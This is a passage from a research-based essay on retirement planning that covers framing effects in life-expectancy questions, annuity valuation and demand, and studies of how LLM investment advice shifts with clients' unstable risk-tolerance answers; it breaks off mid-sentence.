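When asked in conversation how long they expect to live, people are more likely to answer "eighty-something" than to work out their chances of reaching 65, 75, 85 and 95. Comerford and Robinson therefore ran an experiment, with 417 usable responses from UK residents, in which some people gave their chances as percentages and others completed either "I expect to live to age ..." or "I expect to die by age ...".

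When people answered in percentages, the die-by frame lowered estimated life expectancy by six or seven years, much as in the American studies. But when they named an age, those in the die-by frame gave ages about three years older. The researchers had not expected this, so they repeated the named-age questions with a nationally representative British sample of 1,086 people. The average age given was 83.5 in the die-by frame and 81.7 in the live-to frame.

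They could not establish why. A reviewer of their paper suggested that "live to" may make people include only the ages they feel fairly sure of reaching, while "die by" may make them rule out only the ages they feel fairly sure of not reaching. Someone who thinks any age from 80 to 90 is plausible might then answer 82 to the "live to" question and 88 to the "die by" question. If so, the two answers come from different parts of one range, and neither is exactly wrong.

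For an assistant that asks the natural question, the relevant gap is then probably two or three years rather than seven to nine. Whether clients answer with a percentage or an age also matters. In Comerford and Robinson's first study, people in the die-by frame seemed to expect nine fewer years of life if they answered in percentages than if they named an age. Rappange, van Exel and Brouwer (2016), in *A short note on measuring subjective life expectancy*, put both kinds of question to a representative Dutch sample. The averages were 83.6 years from percentages and 80.2 from named ages, and the two measures were only moderately correlated. An assistant that switched formats would therefore change which clients appeared long-lived, as well as shifting the average answer.

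### The Netherlands and Australia

The frame might matter less to people with more practice thinking about probabilities. Teppa, Thorp and Bateman (2015), in *Family, friends and framing*, surveyed 2,123 Dutch and 2,178 Australian adults, and the Dutch belonged to a panel that regularly answers such questions. Respondents rated their chances of living to ages from 75 to 100 on a scale from 0 (no chance) to 10 (certain). They then gave the age they thought they had an even chance of outliving, and a range of ages that they were 90% sure about at each end.

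| | Live-to frame | Die-by frame |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch, chance of being alive at 85 (out of 10) | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| Australian, chance of being alive at 85 (out of 10) | 6.0 | 3.5 |
| Dutch, age they were equally likely to outlive or not | 78.3 | 78.1 |
| Australian, age they were equally likely to outlive or not | 74.1 | 72.2 |

The gap in chances appeared in both countries and at every age the researchers asked about, but it was larger among younger respondents, which is mildly reassuring for a client of 65. When the Dutch respondents gave a single age, the gap almost disappeared, though the frame still affected how uncertain they seemed. Their ranges were about 22 years wide in the die-by frame and 18 in the live-to frame. The Australians' single ages still differed by about two years, in the same direction as their percentages, so the British reversal did not recur. However, the Dutch and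 Australian respondents had just answered several probability questions, whereas the British respondents gave an age straight away.

*Eliciting Survival Expectations of the Elderly in Low-Income Countries*, which uses a survey of older people in India, notes that earlier comparisons of survival and mortality wording had mixed results, and some found no effect. Framing can change how long people expect to live, but the size and even the direction of the change depend on the kind of answer they are asked to give.

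### "34 more years" and "until the age of 84"

Wording also matters when the assistant supplies the figure. In *Temporal Frames of Life Expectancy*, Faro, Tetik and colleagues (2025) compared giving people the same life expectancy as an age ("until the age of 84") and as time left ("34 more years"). The time-left wording made the period feel shorter. London Business School's *Why we think we'll live forever* describes how Faro got the idea at 50, when a calculator showed him both figures for himself. Living to 83 sounded fine to him, but having 33 years left felt short.

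The researchers think that an amount of time prompts people to ask whether it will fit everything they want to do. *Temporal Frames of Life Expectancy*, an earlier poster from the project (Tetik, Faro and Zhang, 2022), reports an experiment in which some participants first listed ten things they wanted to do before they died. Making the list weakened the effect, as expected if it drew people's attention to the time they had left. The wording made little difference for young adults but a noticeable difference from about the mid-forties. In a field experiment with a health app, users who saw their healthy life expectancy as time left were more likely to click through to a health assessment and complete it.

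These studies measured how long a life felt and how people responded, mostly on matters of health, rather than what they did with a pension. Still, an assistant planning to age 90 has to tell the client how long the plan runs, and "25 more years" may feel like a shorter retirement to pay for than "until you are 90".

### What the answers still reveal

The client's answer is still informative. In Payne's studies, women and people in good health expected to live longer, as they should. In the Health and Retirement Study, people who gave themselves a better chance of reaching 75 were less likely to die, though respondents did not lower their estimates enough after a serious illness. An assistant that relied on age and sex alone would ignore what clients know about their own health and family history.

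In 1996, researchers in Japan asked 2,447 people aged 60 and over what age they expected to reach, and 2,054 gave one. ScienceAlert's *How old do you think you will live to be?* reports a 2026 analysis of their survival over the next 28 years. Those who expected to live longer generally did, even after the researchers allowed for age, sex and health. But each extra year of expected life went with only about 0.12 extra years of estimated survival. On that estimate, a client who expects to reach 90 will outlive a similar client who expects to reach 80 by little more than a year on average.

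About 59% of the Japanese respondents whose outcomes were clear lived longer than they had expected. Many had said 80, close to Japan's life expectancy at birth at the time. That average includes people who died young, so it is too low for someone who has already reached 60. Better-educated respondents were more likely to underestimate their lifespans, and *Subjective life expectancy and actual mortality*, a ten-year study of older workers, found the same. Smokers are a well-known exception to this pessimism. *The Annuity Puzzle Revisited* (Hershfield, Shu and colleagues, 2026) reports that they are often too optimistic.

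Economists use the term "survival pessimism" for the tendency to underestimate one's chances of survival. It varies with people's current age and the age they are thinking about. Heimer (2024), in *Subjective Beliefs, Saving, and Spending for Retirement*, draws on a survey he ran with two colleagues. A 30-year-old American has about a 12% chance of living to 95 but believes it is close to zero. A 70-year-old has about a 15% chance and believes it is nearer 20%. Heimer argues that young people think of dramatic causes of death, such as plane crashes, and overestimate their likelihood, while older people think of illness and ageing, which are harder to picture, and underestimate theirs.

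Teppa and colleagues found a related pattern within each person's answers. People were too pessimistic about reaching their seventies, while men in particular were too optimistic about reaching their nineties. The first mistake could lead someone to save too little before retirement, and the second could lead them to spend too cautiously afterwards. Mood may also affect these expectations. *Mortality risks, survival pessimism, and subjective well-Being* (2026) uses the Health and Retirement Study to show that people with higher well-being were less pessimistic about their survival.

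Neither the live-to frame nor the die-by frame produces more realistic answers at every age. Payne and colleagues compared answers with official US figures and found that people in both frames underestimated their chances of reaching ages below 80 and overestimated their chances of reaching older ones. Live-to answers were closer to the official figures below 80, and die-by answers were closer above it. Teppa and colleagues told some respondents how many people in ten born in the same year could expect to reach 75, 85 and 95. Most barely changed their answers, and the Dutch in the live-to frame became slightly more pessimistic.

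### From expected lifespan to the value of an annuity

Suppose an insurer offers our client $7,000 a year for life, with the first payment in a year's time, for $100,000. Leave inflation aside and assume that safe savings earn 3%. If the client is certain to live exactly n more years, the payments are worth

V = 7,000 × [1 − 1.03^(−n)] / 0.03

today. For 17 years that is about $92,000, so the annuity looks like a bad deal. For 25 years it is about $122,000, and it looks like a very good one. The break-even point is 19 years, or age 84. A difference of eight years in expected lifespan is well within the range that Payne and colleagues produced by changing a few words. Even the gap of two or three years between named ages could reverse the verdict for a client whose answer is close to 84.

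Part of the problem is that the calculation treats a guess as a certainty. Mitchell, Hurwitz and Sade (2022) distinguish life expectancy, the average number of years a person has left, from longevity risk. An annuity insures against longevity risk, which no single expected age can describe. A better calculation weights each payment by the chance that the client will be alive to receive it:

V = Σ A × p(t) / (1 + r)^t, summed over t = 1, 2, 3 and so on

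Here A is the yearly payment, r is the interest rate and p(t) is the chance of being alive t years from now. Official mortality statistics can supply p(t). According to US Social Security Administration figures quoted by Shu, one of Payne's co-authors, a 65-year-old man has an expected age at death of 84.1 and a 13% chance of living to 95.

A curve can fill in the ages between. Actuaries often use Gompertz's law, which assumes that the death rate grows by a constant percentage with each year of age. Birungi and Hyndman (2026), in *Habit Formation, Labor Supply, and the Dynamics of Retirement and Annuitization*, use a version with two parameters, m for the most common age at death and λ for how widely deaths spread around it. For a person aged 65 it gives

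p(t) = exp[−e^((65 − m)/λ) × (e^(t/λ) − 1)]

With m = 86.4 and λ = 11.05, the curve matches both of the official figures.

| Age | Chance of being alive | Value today of that year's $7,000, if certain | Value after weighting by the chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 92% | $6,040 | $5,560 |
| 75 | 81% | $5,210 | $4,210 |
| 80 | 66% | $4,490 | $2,960 |
| 85 | 48% | $3,880 | $1,850 |
| 90 | 29% | $3,340 | $960 |
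| 95 | 13% | $2,880 | $370 |
| 100 | 4% | $2,490 | $90 |

Adding up the weighted values for every year gives about $93,500, which is less than the $100,300 the client would calculate by assuming death at 84, the expected age. The total is lower because interest makes distant payments worth less today. Dying five years earlier than expected therefore takes about $21,200 off the value of the payments, while living five years longer adds only $18,300.

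The annuity costs $6,500 more than its payments are worth on average, but that alone does not make it a bad purchase. Insurance nearly always costs more than it pays out on average, and people buy it because it pays when they would need the money most. To provide their own $7,000 a year until 95, the client would need to set aside about $137,000, and would still have a 13% chance of outliving the money.

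The life-cycle model gives a rough estimate of what this protection is worth. Suppose the client has no heirs or other income, discounts future satisfaction at the 3% interest rate, and gets satisfaction u(c) = −1/c from spending c dollars in a year. This common assumption means that a cut in spending hurts more than an equal increase helps. If the client kept the $100,000 in safe savings, the best plan would set each year's spending in proportion to the square root of p(t). The client would spend about $6,000 in the first year, $4,200 at 85 and $2,200 at 95, which is less than the annuity would pay at every age.

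To be as well off without the annuity, this client would need savings of

A × [Σ √p(t) / (1 + r)^t]² / [Σ p(t) / (1 + r)^t]

or about $141,000. That is over $40,000 more than the annuity costs. If the client also receives $28,800 a year from Social Security, the figure falls to about $116,000, because they could never be left with nothing. A wish to leave an inheritance or a risk of large medical bills would lower it further, perhaps below the price. Someone who knows only that the client expects to reach 84 can calculate none of this.

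The wording still matters when a full set of chances replaces a single age, if those chances come from the client. Suppose our client gives the same answers as the average person in Payne's first study, whose respondents were adults of all ages. We keep λ the same and adjust m until the curve matches the stated chance of reaching 85. With the live-to answer of 55%, the annuity's payments are worth about $100,000 on average, almost exactly the price. With the die-by answer of 32%, they are worth about $80,000. Birungi and Hyndman show that people who are pessimistic about their own survival rationally avoid annuities or delay buying them. A client whose pessimism came from the wording of a question would also avoid or delay buying one.

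## How the description of an annuity changes the wish to buy one

Suppose our client and the assistant agree on the client's chances of living to each age, and therefore on what an annuity's payments are worth on average. Whether the client buys the annuity can also depend on how the assistant describes it. The insurer is offering $7,000 a year for life in exchange for $100,000. The assistant could truthfully say that this would let the client spend an extra $583 a month for life, and that the payments end at death. It could also truthfully say that the client would be investing $100,000, earning about 3.4% a year if they live to 85 and losing $30,000 if they die at 75. In experiments, most people favour an annuity after reading about the spending it supports, and most reject it after reading about it as an investment.

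### Constructed preferences

A constructed preference is one that a person forms when asked about it, from whatever considerations come to mind. An adviser can use mortality statistics to show that a client's constructed belief about lifespan is unrealistic, but has no comparable data on how much the client ought to value leaving money to a grandchild.

A client who refuses an annuity because they think the payments stop after 20 years has a mistaken belief, and the refusal should disappear once someone corrects it. A client who wants the annuity in March but refuses it in June because their daughter has lost her job has changed their mind. They can give the reason, and in June they would refuse however the assistant described the product. A client with a constructed preference might accept the annuity under one description and refuse it under another, even though neither their circumstances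 nor the contract has changed.

Researchers cannot tell from a single answer which of these explains it, so they give randomly chosen groups different descriptions of the same product and compare the results. In their review of this research, Hershfield and colleagues describe people's preferences about annuities as "constructed and unstable rather than fixed". They cite experiments in which the value people put on an annuity depended on the first number they saw.

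### Spending or investing

Brown, Kling and colleagues (2008), in *Why Don't People Insure Late Life Consumption*, proposed that people judge annuities in a narrow "investment frame", which focuses on risk and return. An annuity then looks like a gamble on living a long time, with no large payoff even for those who do. In a "consumption frame", which focuses on what people can spend over their lives, the same annuity looks safe.

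J-PAL's *Why Don't People Insure Late Life Consumption in the United States?* describes an online survey of 1,342 Americans over 50 that tested this. Each question presented two fictional people who had made different choices and asked who had chosen better. Both received $1,000 a month from Social Security, had some savings and had already set aside money for their children. These details were meant to keep worries about emergencies and inheritances from deciding the answer. One option was a life annuity paying $650 a month until death. The alternatives were a savings account earning 4% interest, a government bond paying $400 a month forever, and fixed payments of $500 a month for 35 years or $650 a month for 20.

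Half of the respondents read about what each person had invested and earned. The others read how much each person could spend and for how long. No one saw the words "annuity", "bond" or "savings account". Of those who read about spending, 72% preferred the annuity to the savings account, compared with 21% of those who read about investing. When the alternative was the 35-year payments, 76% and 40% preferred the annuity. If the two groups were otherwise alike, at least half of all respondents would have chosen differently between the annuity and the savings account had they read the other version.

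Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), ran a similar experiment in 2014, just before retirees gained more freedom over how to take their pensions. The polling firm YouGov asked 907 people aged 55 to 75 what a 65-year-old with a £100,000 pot should do. The annuity paid £500 a month, on top of £600 from the state pension. The table gives the share who preferred the annuity to each alternative, according to the FCA's *Does the framing of retirement income options matter?* (2014).

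| Alternative to the annuity | Described by spending | Described by spending, with the word "annuity" | Described as an investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings account: £360 a month for life, or £500 until 90 | 66% | 50% | 17% |
| £400 a month until 100 | 75% | 67% | 32% |
| £540 a month until 85 | 72% | 65% | 31% |

Adding the word "annuity" cut the share of people who chose the product by 16 percentage points in the first comparison. The effect was smaller in the other two, and in the last it could have been due to chance. The FCA suspected that years of bad press about falling annuity rates had given the word a poor reputation.

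The investment version also told people that the pot held £100,000, which the spending version left out. The FCA argued that this figure didn't help people choose. That is debatable, because without it a reader can't tell that someone who spends only £360 a month will leave the whole £100,000 to their heirs. Some people might have been responding to this extra information about the inheritance. If so, the investment version should also have put them off spending the pot by 85, which leaves much less to heirs than the savings account does. But the description mattered only when one of the options was an annuity. When people chose between the savings account and spending the pot by 85, 66% chose to spend the pot in the spending version and 70% in the investment version.

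Irish researchers working with the national pensions regulator found a similar effect in two laboratory experiments. In *The framing of options for retirement* (2018), people who first thought of their pension as a "nest egg" or "pension pot" required a higher annuity rate than people who first thought of it as retirement income. The difference implies that thinking in terms of income would more than double demand at market rates. Most savers learn to think of a pot instead because, as the FCA points out, their provider tells them its size throughout their working lives. A client who opens a chat by typing that they have $300,000 is already thinking of the pension as a sum of money.

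### What hypothetical choices can show

None of these respondents spent any money, and Brown's were judging strangers' choices. Surveys like these overstate how many people would buy. Hershfield and colleagues report that roughly half of American consumers say they would favour buying an annuity, but about 12% buy one. The 72% is therefore not a forecast of how many people would buy an annuity if it were described better.

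The gap between randomly chosen groups is more trustworthy, because whatever inflates the answers should inflate them in both groups. But it could be larger than the gap among real buyers. A survey respondent sees only the description on the screen. Someone about to spend $100,000 on an annuity has probably also heard different descriptions from an insurer, a newspaper and a relative, so one more may have little effect. A client who relies on a single conversation with an AI assistant is more like the survey respondent.

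### Part of the pot, and inflation

Some changes to the question raise demand for annuities even when people's preferences are stable. In two large surveys of hypothetical choices, people put more of their wealth into annuities when they could convert a fraction of it than when they had to choose all or nothing (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, *What Makes Annuitization More Appealing?*, 2013; final version 2014). We would expect this if many people consistently want both some guaranteed income and some accessible savings, but keep the savings when they can't have both. An assistant that asks our client "annuity or drawdown?" could record a refusal from someone who would happily have converted $100,000 of the $300,000.

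Respondents also rarely chose payments that lose purchasing power over time when they could have payments of equal expected value that held steady or grew. The insurer's $7,000 a year loses purchasing power in this way. If prices rise by 2.5% a year, in 20 years it will buy what about $4,300 buys now. A description that gives the monthly income without mentioning inflation therefore makes the annuity more attractive, because people care about this loss when they see it.

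### Mentioning death

Beshears and colleagues also showed some respondents mortality tables, which give the chances of survival for people of their age and sex. According to Robinson and Comerford (2020), in *The Effect on Annuities Preference of Prompts to Consider Life Expectancy*, demand for annuities fell. Economists who think people buy too few annuities because they underestimate their lifespans would have expected the opposite. Beshears and colleagues speculated that the tables had led people to revise how long they expected to live.

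Linda Court Salisbury and Gergana Nenkov, who study marketing at Boston College, suggest instead that people avoid annuities because considering one makes them think about death, which is unpleasant. They ran four studies with 748 adults in total. In one, participants imagined retiring at 65 and considered either an annuity or an Individual Retirement Account (IRA), a personal investment account with tax advantages. According to NAPA, an American association of retirement plan advisers, 40% of those considering the annuity had thoughts related to death, compared with 1% of those considering the IRA.

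In another of the studies, some participants read a brochure that promised payments "each year you live", and others read "each year you live until you die". Robinson and Comerford report that the last three words, which add no information, cut the share choosing the annuity from 36% to 26%. The four studies had 748 participants in total, so a ten-point gap in any one of them is imprecise, but the result recurred. PLANSPONSOR's *Thoughts of Mortality May Inhibit Annuity Use* reports an average fall of 11.5 points across the studies. The researchers do not think this effect explains the whole annuity puzzle, only that it helps, according to Boston College's *Researchers find out why Americans don't buy more annuities*.

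### When asking about lifespan changes the choice

Public guidance websites in Britain and the United States have encouraged people approaching retirement to consider how long they might live, and link to life-expectancy calculators. Robinson and Comerford found no published test of how this prompt affects people's decisions, so they ran one in June 2016 with 2,096 adults chosen to match the UK population by age, sex and region.

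Each participant first completed one of four sentences. They then imagined reaching retirement with a pension pot of unstated size and chose between a guaranteed income and cash. The guaranteed income meant taking a quarter of the pot tax-free and buying an annuity with the rest. They could take the cash all at once or in chunks. The question included a reminder of their earlier answer, for example that they had said they expected to live to 84. Afterwards they ranked five features of a retirement plan by importance.

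| Sentence to complete | Chose the annuity | Ranked not running out of money first |
|---|---|---|
| "I took part in formal education for a total of __ years" (control) | 73% | 52% |
| "I expect my retirement to last __ years" | 69% | 47% |
| "I expect to live to age __" | 67% | 43% |
| "I expect to die by age __" | 64% | 47% |

The share choosing the annuity was lower after each question about the future. The four-point fall after the question about retirement could be chance, but the falls after the two questions about lifespan probably are not. The "die by" question lowered the share by between 3 and 15 points, allowing for sampling error. The results barely changed when the researchers adjusted for income, health, children and other characteristics, or when they left out people already drawing a pension.

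The "die by" group was three points below the "live to" group, a gap too small to distinguish from chance. The clearest finding is that asking about lifespan lowers demand with either wording. An assistant that asks about lifespan to value an annuity may therefore make the client less willing to buy one.

Robinson and Comerford had expected the opposite, and they do not settle on an explanation. People may have been avoiding a reminder of death, as Salisbury and Nenkov suggest, or they may have started thinking about what they would leave behind. Compared with the control group, the "die by" group ranked leaving money to relatives higher and knowing exactly what their income would be lower, although few people in any group ranked an inheritance first.

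Working out an age may also have made people less optimistic about their lifespans, so that an annuity looked like worse value. This is hard to accept as the whole explanation, because in the pair's earlier study of lifespan framing, a British sample given the same two sentences named later ages after "die by" than after "live to". If that happened here too, the group that expected to live longest wanted annuities least. Finally, the question may have made people notice how uncertain their lifespan is. That uncertainty is the reason to insure, but it makes an annuity look riskier to someone who sees it as a bet on living long.

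Participants in the experiment could not choose drawdown or an annuity that also covers a spouse, and over 40% of them had no defined contribution pension. The researchers warn against reading the 73% as a forecast of demand. Every group answered an opening question, so the question about schooling might have raised demand instead of leaving it unchanged. The researchers checked whether people with more years of education, who might have responded more strongly to that question, chose the annuity more often, and found almost no link.

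The researchers concluded that Britain's Pension Wise website should remove its prompt immediately, until more research was done. This assumes that most of the annuity purchases the prompt prevented would have been good ones. For a client with heirs or a serious illness, a reminder of death could lead to a better decision. Whether an adviser should go by the client's answer before or after the reminder is a separate question.

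### Longevity information that raised demand

Thinking about lifespan doesn't always put people off annuities. *Testing Methods to Enhance Longevity Awareness* (Mitchell, Sade and Hurwitz, 2022) surveyed 5,108 Americans aged 35 to 83. Half of them advised a fictional single, childless 60-year-old who will retire at 65 with $100,000 in savings and $1,400 a month from Social Security. They could recommend withdrawing the savings at once or taking $500 a month for life, and some could also recommend half of each. The other half of the sample was asked how much a 40-year-old should save.

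Some respondents also read that 65-year-old American men live another 18.1 years on average. Others read that 22.3% of these men, or 33.2% of women the same age, survive to 90 or beyond. Neither fact changed the advice on saving, but both raised the share recommending the annuity. The increase was clearest among people who had underestimated their own chances of a long life. In that group, reading the average lifespan raised the share by about 10 points, from 75.5%, and reading the chance of reaching 90 raised it by about 7. People who had overestimated their chances did not become significantly less keen on annuities.

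Several differences might explain why this study and the British one found opposite effects, but no one has tested these explanations against each other. The Americans were thinking about someone else's death, which is easier than thinking about one's own. Mr Smith has no children, so a reminder that he will die doesn't raise the question of what they would inherit. The Americans were also given a statistic about longevity, while the British had to make their own guess. Over half of the Americans, including many in the comparison group, answered questions about their own survival before they gave any advice, so the study measures the effect of adding a statistic but not the effect of being asked. It is quite possible that a question about lifespan lowers demand and a fact about longevity then raises it.

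That last explanation does not fit Beshears and colleagues' mortality tables, which were also factual but lowered demand. Those tables, however, concerned the respondents themselves. All three studies would make sense if people react differently to information about their own death than to information about someone else's, but newer evidence counts against this. In *Financial regret at older ages and longevity awareness*, Hurwitz and Mitchell (2025) found that giving older Americans objective survival probabilities increased their regret about not having lifetime income by 43%, even though they were thinking about their own lives. But regretting a past decision doesn't require giving up savings, as buying an annuity does.

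Who receives the information also matters. In Hurwitz and Mitchell's *How Longevity and Health Information Shapes Retirement Advice* (2025), amateur advisers reacted mainly to simple cues, while professionals were more sensitive to facts about the client. Mr Smith's advisers were members of the public, and a striking percentage is a simple cue.

Reading about finances can also change how long people expect to live. Respondents who read about Mr Smith's finances before estimating their own survival chances overestimated them by about 5 points less than those who estimated first. An assistant that asks about lifespan and then savings may therefore get different answers from one that asks in the reverse order.

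### A game with a right answer

In all of these studies, no one knows what the respondents should have chosen. If 72% want the annuity under one description and 21% under another, many people in at least one group are choosing wrongly, but the survey cannot show which group. Luttmer, de Oliveira and Taubinsky (2025), in *Failures of Contingent Reasoning in Annuitization Decisions*, avoided this problem with a game in which buying the annuity always paid best. They recruited 3,038 people from a panel designed to represent US households and paid them according to their choices. Participants had to pass a comprehension test to take part.

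Each player had 90 tokens when "young" and an even chance of surviving to be "old". Players needed at least 40 tokens in each stage they reached, and every token from the 41st to the 80th earned 25 cents. Players who did not survive lost the tokens they had saved for old age. A player without an annuity had to save 40 tokens, which left 50 to spend when young and earned $2.50. The annuity cost 20 tokens and paid 30 in old age, so a buyer had to save only 10 more, which left 60 to spend when young and earned $5.00. Like a real annuity, it cost more than it would pay out on average, which was 15 tokens.

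According to the 2023 draft by Luttmer and colleagues, 71% of players bought the annuity, and 88% did when the price fell to 10 tokens. Most of those who refused at the higher price therefore seem to have misjudged what the annuity was worth, rather than avoided annuities on principle.

One of the researchers' two explanations was that an annuity feels wrong as insurance because it pays out after something good, a long life, whereas fire insurance pays out after a disaster. To test this, they designed a version in which every player reached old age but might have no income then, and could buy insurance against that loss. The best strategy and its payoff were unchanged. The researchers had predicted that take-up would rise, but it fell by about 6 points.

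Their other idea was that people struggle with contingent reasoning, working out what they would do, and how they would end up, in each possible situation. Someone who looks only at the annuity's price sees a loss of 20 tokens. To see the benefit, they have to realise that the annuity would let them save 30 fewer tokens. When the researchers presented the options side by side, so that having no annuity was no longer the starting point, 75% chose the annuity. When players also decided how much they would save with and without it before choosing, 81% did. When the screen showed how many tokens each option would leave in each stage, without mentioning annuities or savings, 87% did.

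Telling players how much they "had to" save under each option was a less successful attempt at clarity. It raised take-up only slightly, even though players had chosen the amounts themselves. The researchers suspect that players felt they had lost control of the decision.

### What the game does to the framing explanation

Brown and colleagues argued that people reject annuities because they see them as investments. Hershfield and colleagues recommend presenting them instead as "consumption insurance" that protects a retiree's spending. Hershfield has received research support and consulting fees from the insurer Prudential, and a co-author is a paid trustee of TIAA, which provides annuities. In the game, describing the choice as insurance did not help, and players responded much the same whether the researchers called the product an annuity, insurance or Social Security. The British public's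 dislike of the word "annuity" may have had more to do with newspaper coverage than with the product, or it may matter less when people can earn money by choosing well.

The game does offer a reason why descriptions of spending work. In Brown's survey, respondents in the consumption frame read how much each person could spend and for how long, so they were spared the contingent reasoning that respondents in the investment frame had to do themselves. On this reading, some of the gap between 72% and 21% comes from people failing to work out a consequence, which is closer to a mistaken belief than to an unstable wish. An earlier survey experiment by Brown, Kapteyn and colleagues supports this, since people became better at valuing an annuity when they had to think at the same time about how quickly to spend their savings.

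Mistakes about annuities are unlikely to explain the whole 51-point gap between Brown's two frames. The clearest layout in the game raised take-up by only 12 points. The game also had no heirs, no medical bills and no real death, only a screen on which a player "didn't survive". It can show that people make mistakes about annuities, but not whether they would still be torn once they stopped making them. The words "until you die" don't hide any consequence of buying an annuity, yet they still changed people's choices.

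The game suggests showing our client what they could spend at 70, 80 and 90, and what they would leave to their heirs, with and without the annuity. This would help some clients more than others. Luttmer and colleagues scored players on financial literacy, understanding of the game and quality of saving decisions. Making the consequences clear raised take-up four times as much among the higher-scoring half as among the lower. Asking players to settle their saving first did not help the lower-scoring half. Only screens that showed just the final number of tokens helped them, and a real retirement is hard to reduce to such a number.

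## How strongly AI advice follows an unstable answer

Our client might expect to live to 82 or to 90, and might want an annuity or refuse it, depending on how someone asks. This affects the client's retirement only if the assistant's recommendation changes with the answer. The best measurements cover how the recommended share of savings in stocks changes with the investment risk a person says they will take, rather than how annuity advice changes with answers about life expectancy or annuities.

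### Three reasons for different advice

Suppose the client consults an assistant in March and again in June. It recommends 60% in stocks the first time and 30% the second, although the client's finances are the same. The client may have answered a question differently. The LLM may have produced a different reply by chance. Or the client may have given the same facts in different words, and the wording may have changed the LLM's recommendation.

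A developer can detect chance variation by sending the same message many times, and can reduce it by averaging the replies. Rewording the message without changing the facts shows whether the advice is sensitive to wording. Neither test reveals the effect of a person's unstable answer, because an assistant that recommends fewer stocks to someone who now says they dislike risk appears to be working correctly. A tester needs two answers from the same person to see the problem.

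### The same question two years later

Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Same Person, Different Advice*, took such pairs of answers from two existing studies. In the larger one, the US Federal Reserve interviewed households in 2007 and again in 2009, asking each time which of four statements came closest to the financial risk they were willing to take. The statements ranged from no risk to substantial risks for substantial returns. In 3,712 households the same person answered both times. Of these people, 41% chose a different statement the second time, and 7.5% moved by two levels or more.

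Retest reliability is how closely people's answers match when they answer the same question again later. Researchers usually measure it as a correlation, which would be 1 if everyone kept their exact position relative to everyone else and 0 if first answers didn't help predict second ones. Here the correlation was 0.47.

The 2008 financial crisis fell between the two interviews, so some people probably had good reason to change their answers. The average answer barely changed, which rules out a general drop in willingness to take risks but not real changes in opposite directions. In the smaller study, researchers in Basel and Berlin asked 171 people to rate their willingness to take financial risks from 0 to 10, then asked again six months later, with no crisis in between. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.57, and 36% of people changed theirs by two points or more.

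### Changing one line of the profile

In October 2026, Bakshi and colleagues asked seven LLMs to advise 800 of the American households. Each profile gave the household's age, education, income, net worth and financial assets, then the risk question and one of the person's two answers. One client was 46, had a high school diploma, a household income of $43,000 and $37,000 in financial assets, and would take average risks for average returns. The model had to reply with only the percentage to hold in stocks. The researchers then sent the profile again with the person's other answer, keeping everything else at its 2007 value.

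The table shows the swing in percentage points. The swing is the average change in the recommended stock share when a person answers the same question differently the second time and nothing else changes.

| Model | Swing, all households | Swing, households whose answer changed | Same prompt sent twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10.5 | 24.1 | 1.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.9 | 27.4 | 2.8 |
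| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.8 | 32.2 | 1.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15.3 | 34.7 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14.9 | 35.1 | 0.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 15.3 | 34.9 | 1.7 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.3 | 34.3 | 4.2 |

The first column is lower than the second because it includes households that gave the same answer twice, and their advice hardly changed. The recommended share changed by 20 points or more for between 23% and 35% of all households, depending on the model.

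Younger clients got the least stable advice. Averaged over the models, the swing was 20.4 points for households under 40 and 10.0 for those aged 60 and over. Younger people changed their answers more often (53% against 34%), and the models also reacted more strongly to a young client's answer. The researchers described 100 other households to the models eleven times each, once at every point of a 0–10 risk scale. Each step up the scale added 8.4 points to the recommended stock share for clients under 40 and 5.2 for those 60 and over. At the top of the scale, the models recommended 85% in stocks to the younger group and 55% to the older one. Poorer households also had larger swings, but most of that difference disappeared once the researchers allowed for age, income and education.

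Our client, at 65, is in the steadier group. But among households aged 60 and over whose answer changed, advice still moved by 29 percentage points on average, or about $88,000 of a $300,000 pot.

Chance contributed little, as the last column shows, and the swing stayed about the same when the researchers set the models' randomness to its minimum. But the models received a complete profile and replied with a single number, which leaves little room for chance. According to Choukhmane and colleagues, a 2026 paper by Rumpf, Haliassos and others found substantial randomness in LLM recommendations. People's own messages usually leave more unspecified, so the model's replies may vary more.

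Bakshi and colleagues also tried three rewordings, in which the system had to act in the client's best interest, the client spoke in the first person, or the model divided the money among stocks, bonds and cash. None changed any model's swing by more than 2.5 points. But each prompt was a single message. In a real conversation, an assistant might ask why the client has become more cautious, or the client's latest remark might sway it even more.

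### One answer outweighs the rest

The swing is large because the models give the risk question so much weight. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) use the term heuristic collapse for cases where a decision that should depend on many facts comes to depend on one or two. They invented 1,000 clients whose age, income, savings, debt, risk tolerance and other details varied almost independently. OpenAI's GPT-4o and three versions of its GPT-5.4 then built each client a portfolio from a list of 20 products. Ross and Lo fitted simpler statistical models to predict the LLMs' choices from the clients' details, and checked which details contributed most to the predictions.

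Stated risk tolerance carried 88% of the weight in predicting the share of stocks GPT-4o recommended, and 55% for the full GPT-5.4. Age and investment horizon carried much less weight, and income almost none. Requiring the models to search the web first changed these results only modestly. The weight on risk tolerance fell to 81% for GPT-4o and 51% for the full GPT-5.4, but rose from 54% to 63% for the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini. Searching also made the GPT-5.4 models' portfolios more similar across clients.

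These percentages partly reflect how Ross and Lo built their sample. They spread the clients evenly over four levels of risk tolerance, whereas real people cluster towards the cautious end. Risk tolerance therefore varied more in the sample than it does in real life, which gave it more chance to affect the result. Relying on one detail can also be reasonable. Whether a client was saving for someone's education largely determined the use of tax-advantaged accounts, which makes sense because the list included a college savings plan.

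Still, a risk question measures only willingness to take risk. Suitability also requires a recommendation to fit the client's circumstances and goals, including their capacity to bear a loss. A retiree with $28,800 a year from Social Security could get through a market crash that would ruin someone with no income outside their investments, even if both gave the same answer.

Newer models have not clearly solved this problem. When the risk rating was 0, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no stocks for any of Bakshi's 100 clients, whatever their age, wealth or horizon. *One Advisor for the Whole World?* describes a test of leading models on the same portfolio problem in 21 countries, using each country's language. The advice was nearly the same across countries, though the explanations mentioned local conditions. The models also did not account for a household's balance sheet, even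 when the prompt stated it.

### How far should the advice move?

Advice ought to respond to the risk answer to some extent, because the answer contains information. The psychologist Truman Kelley gave a rule for this kind of problem in a 1927 book on educational testing, where a pupil's mark is part ability and part luck. Kelley's estimate pulls an unreliable score towards what one would expect of similar people. Bakshi and colleagues use the version

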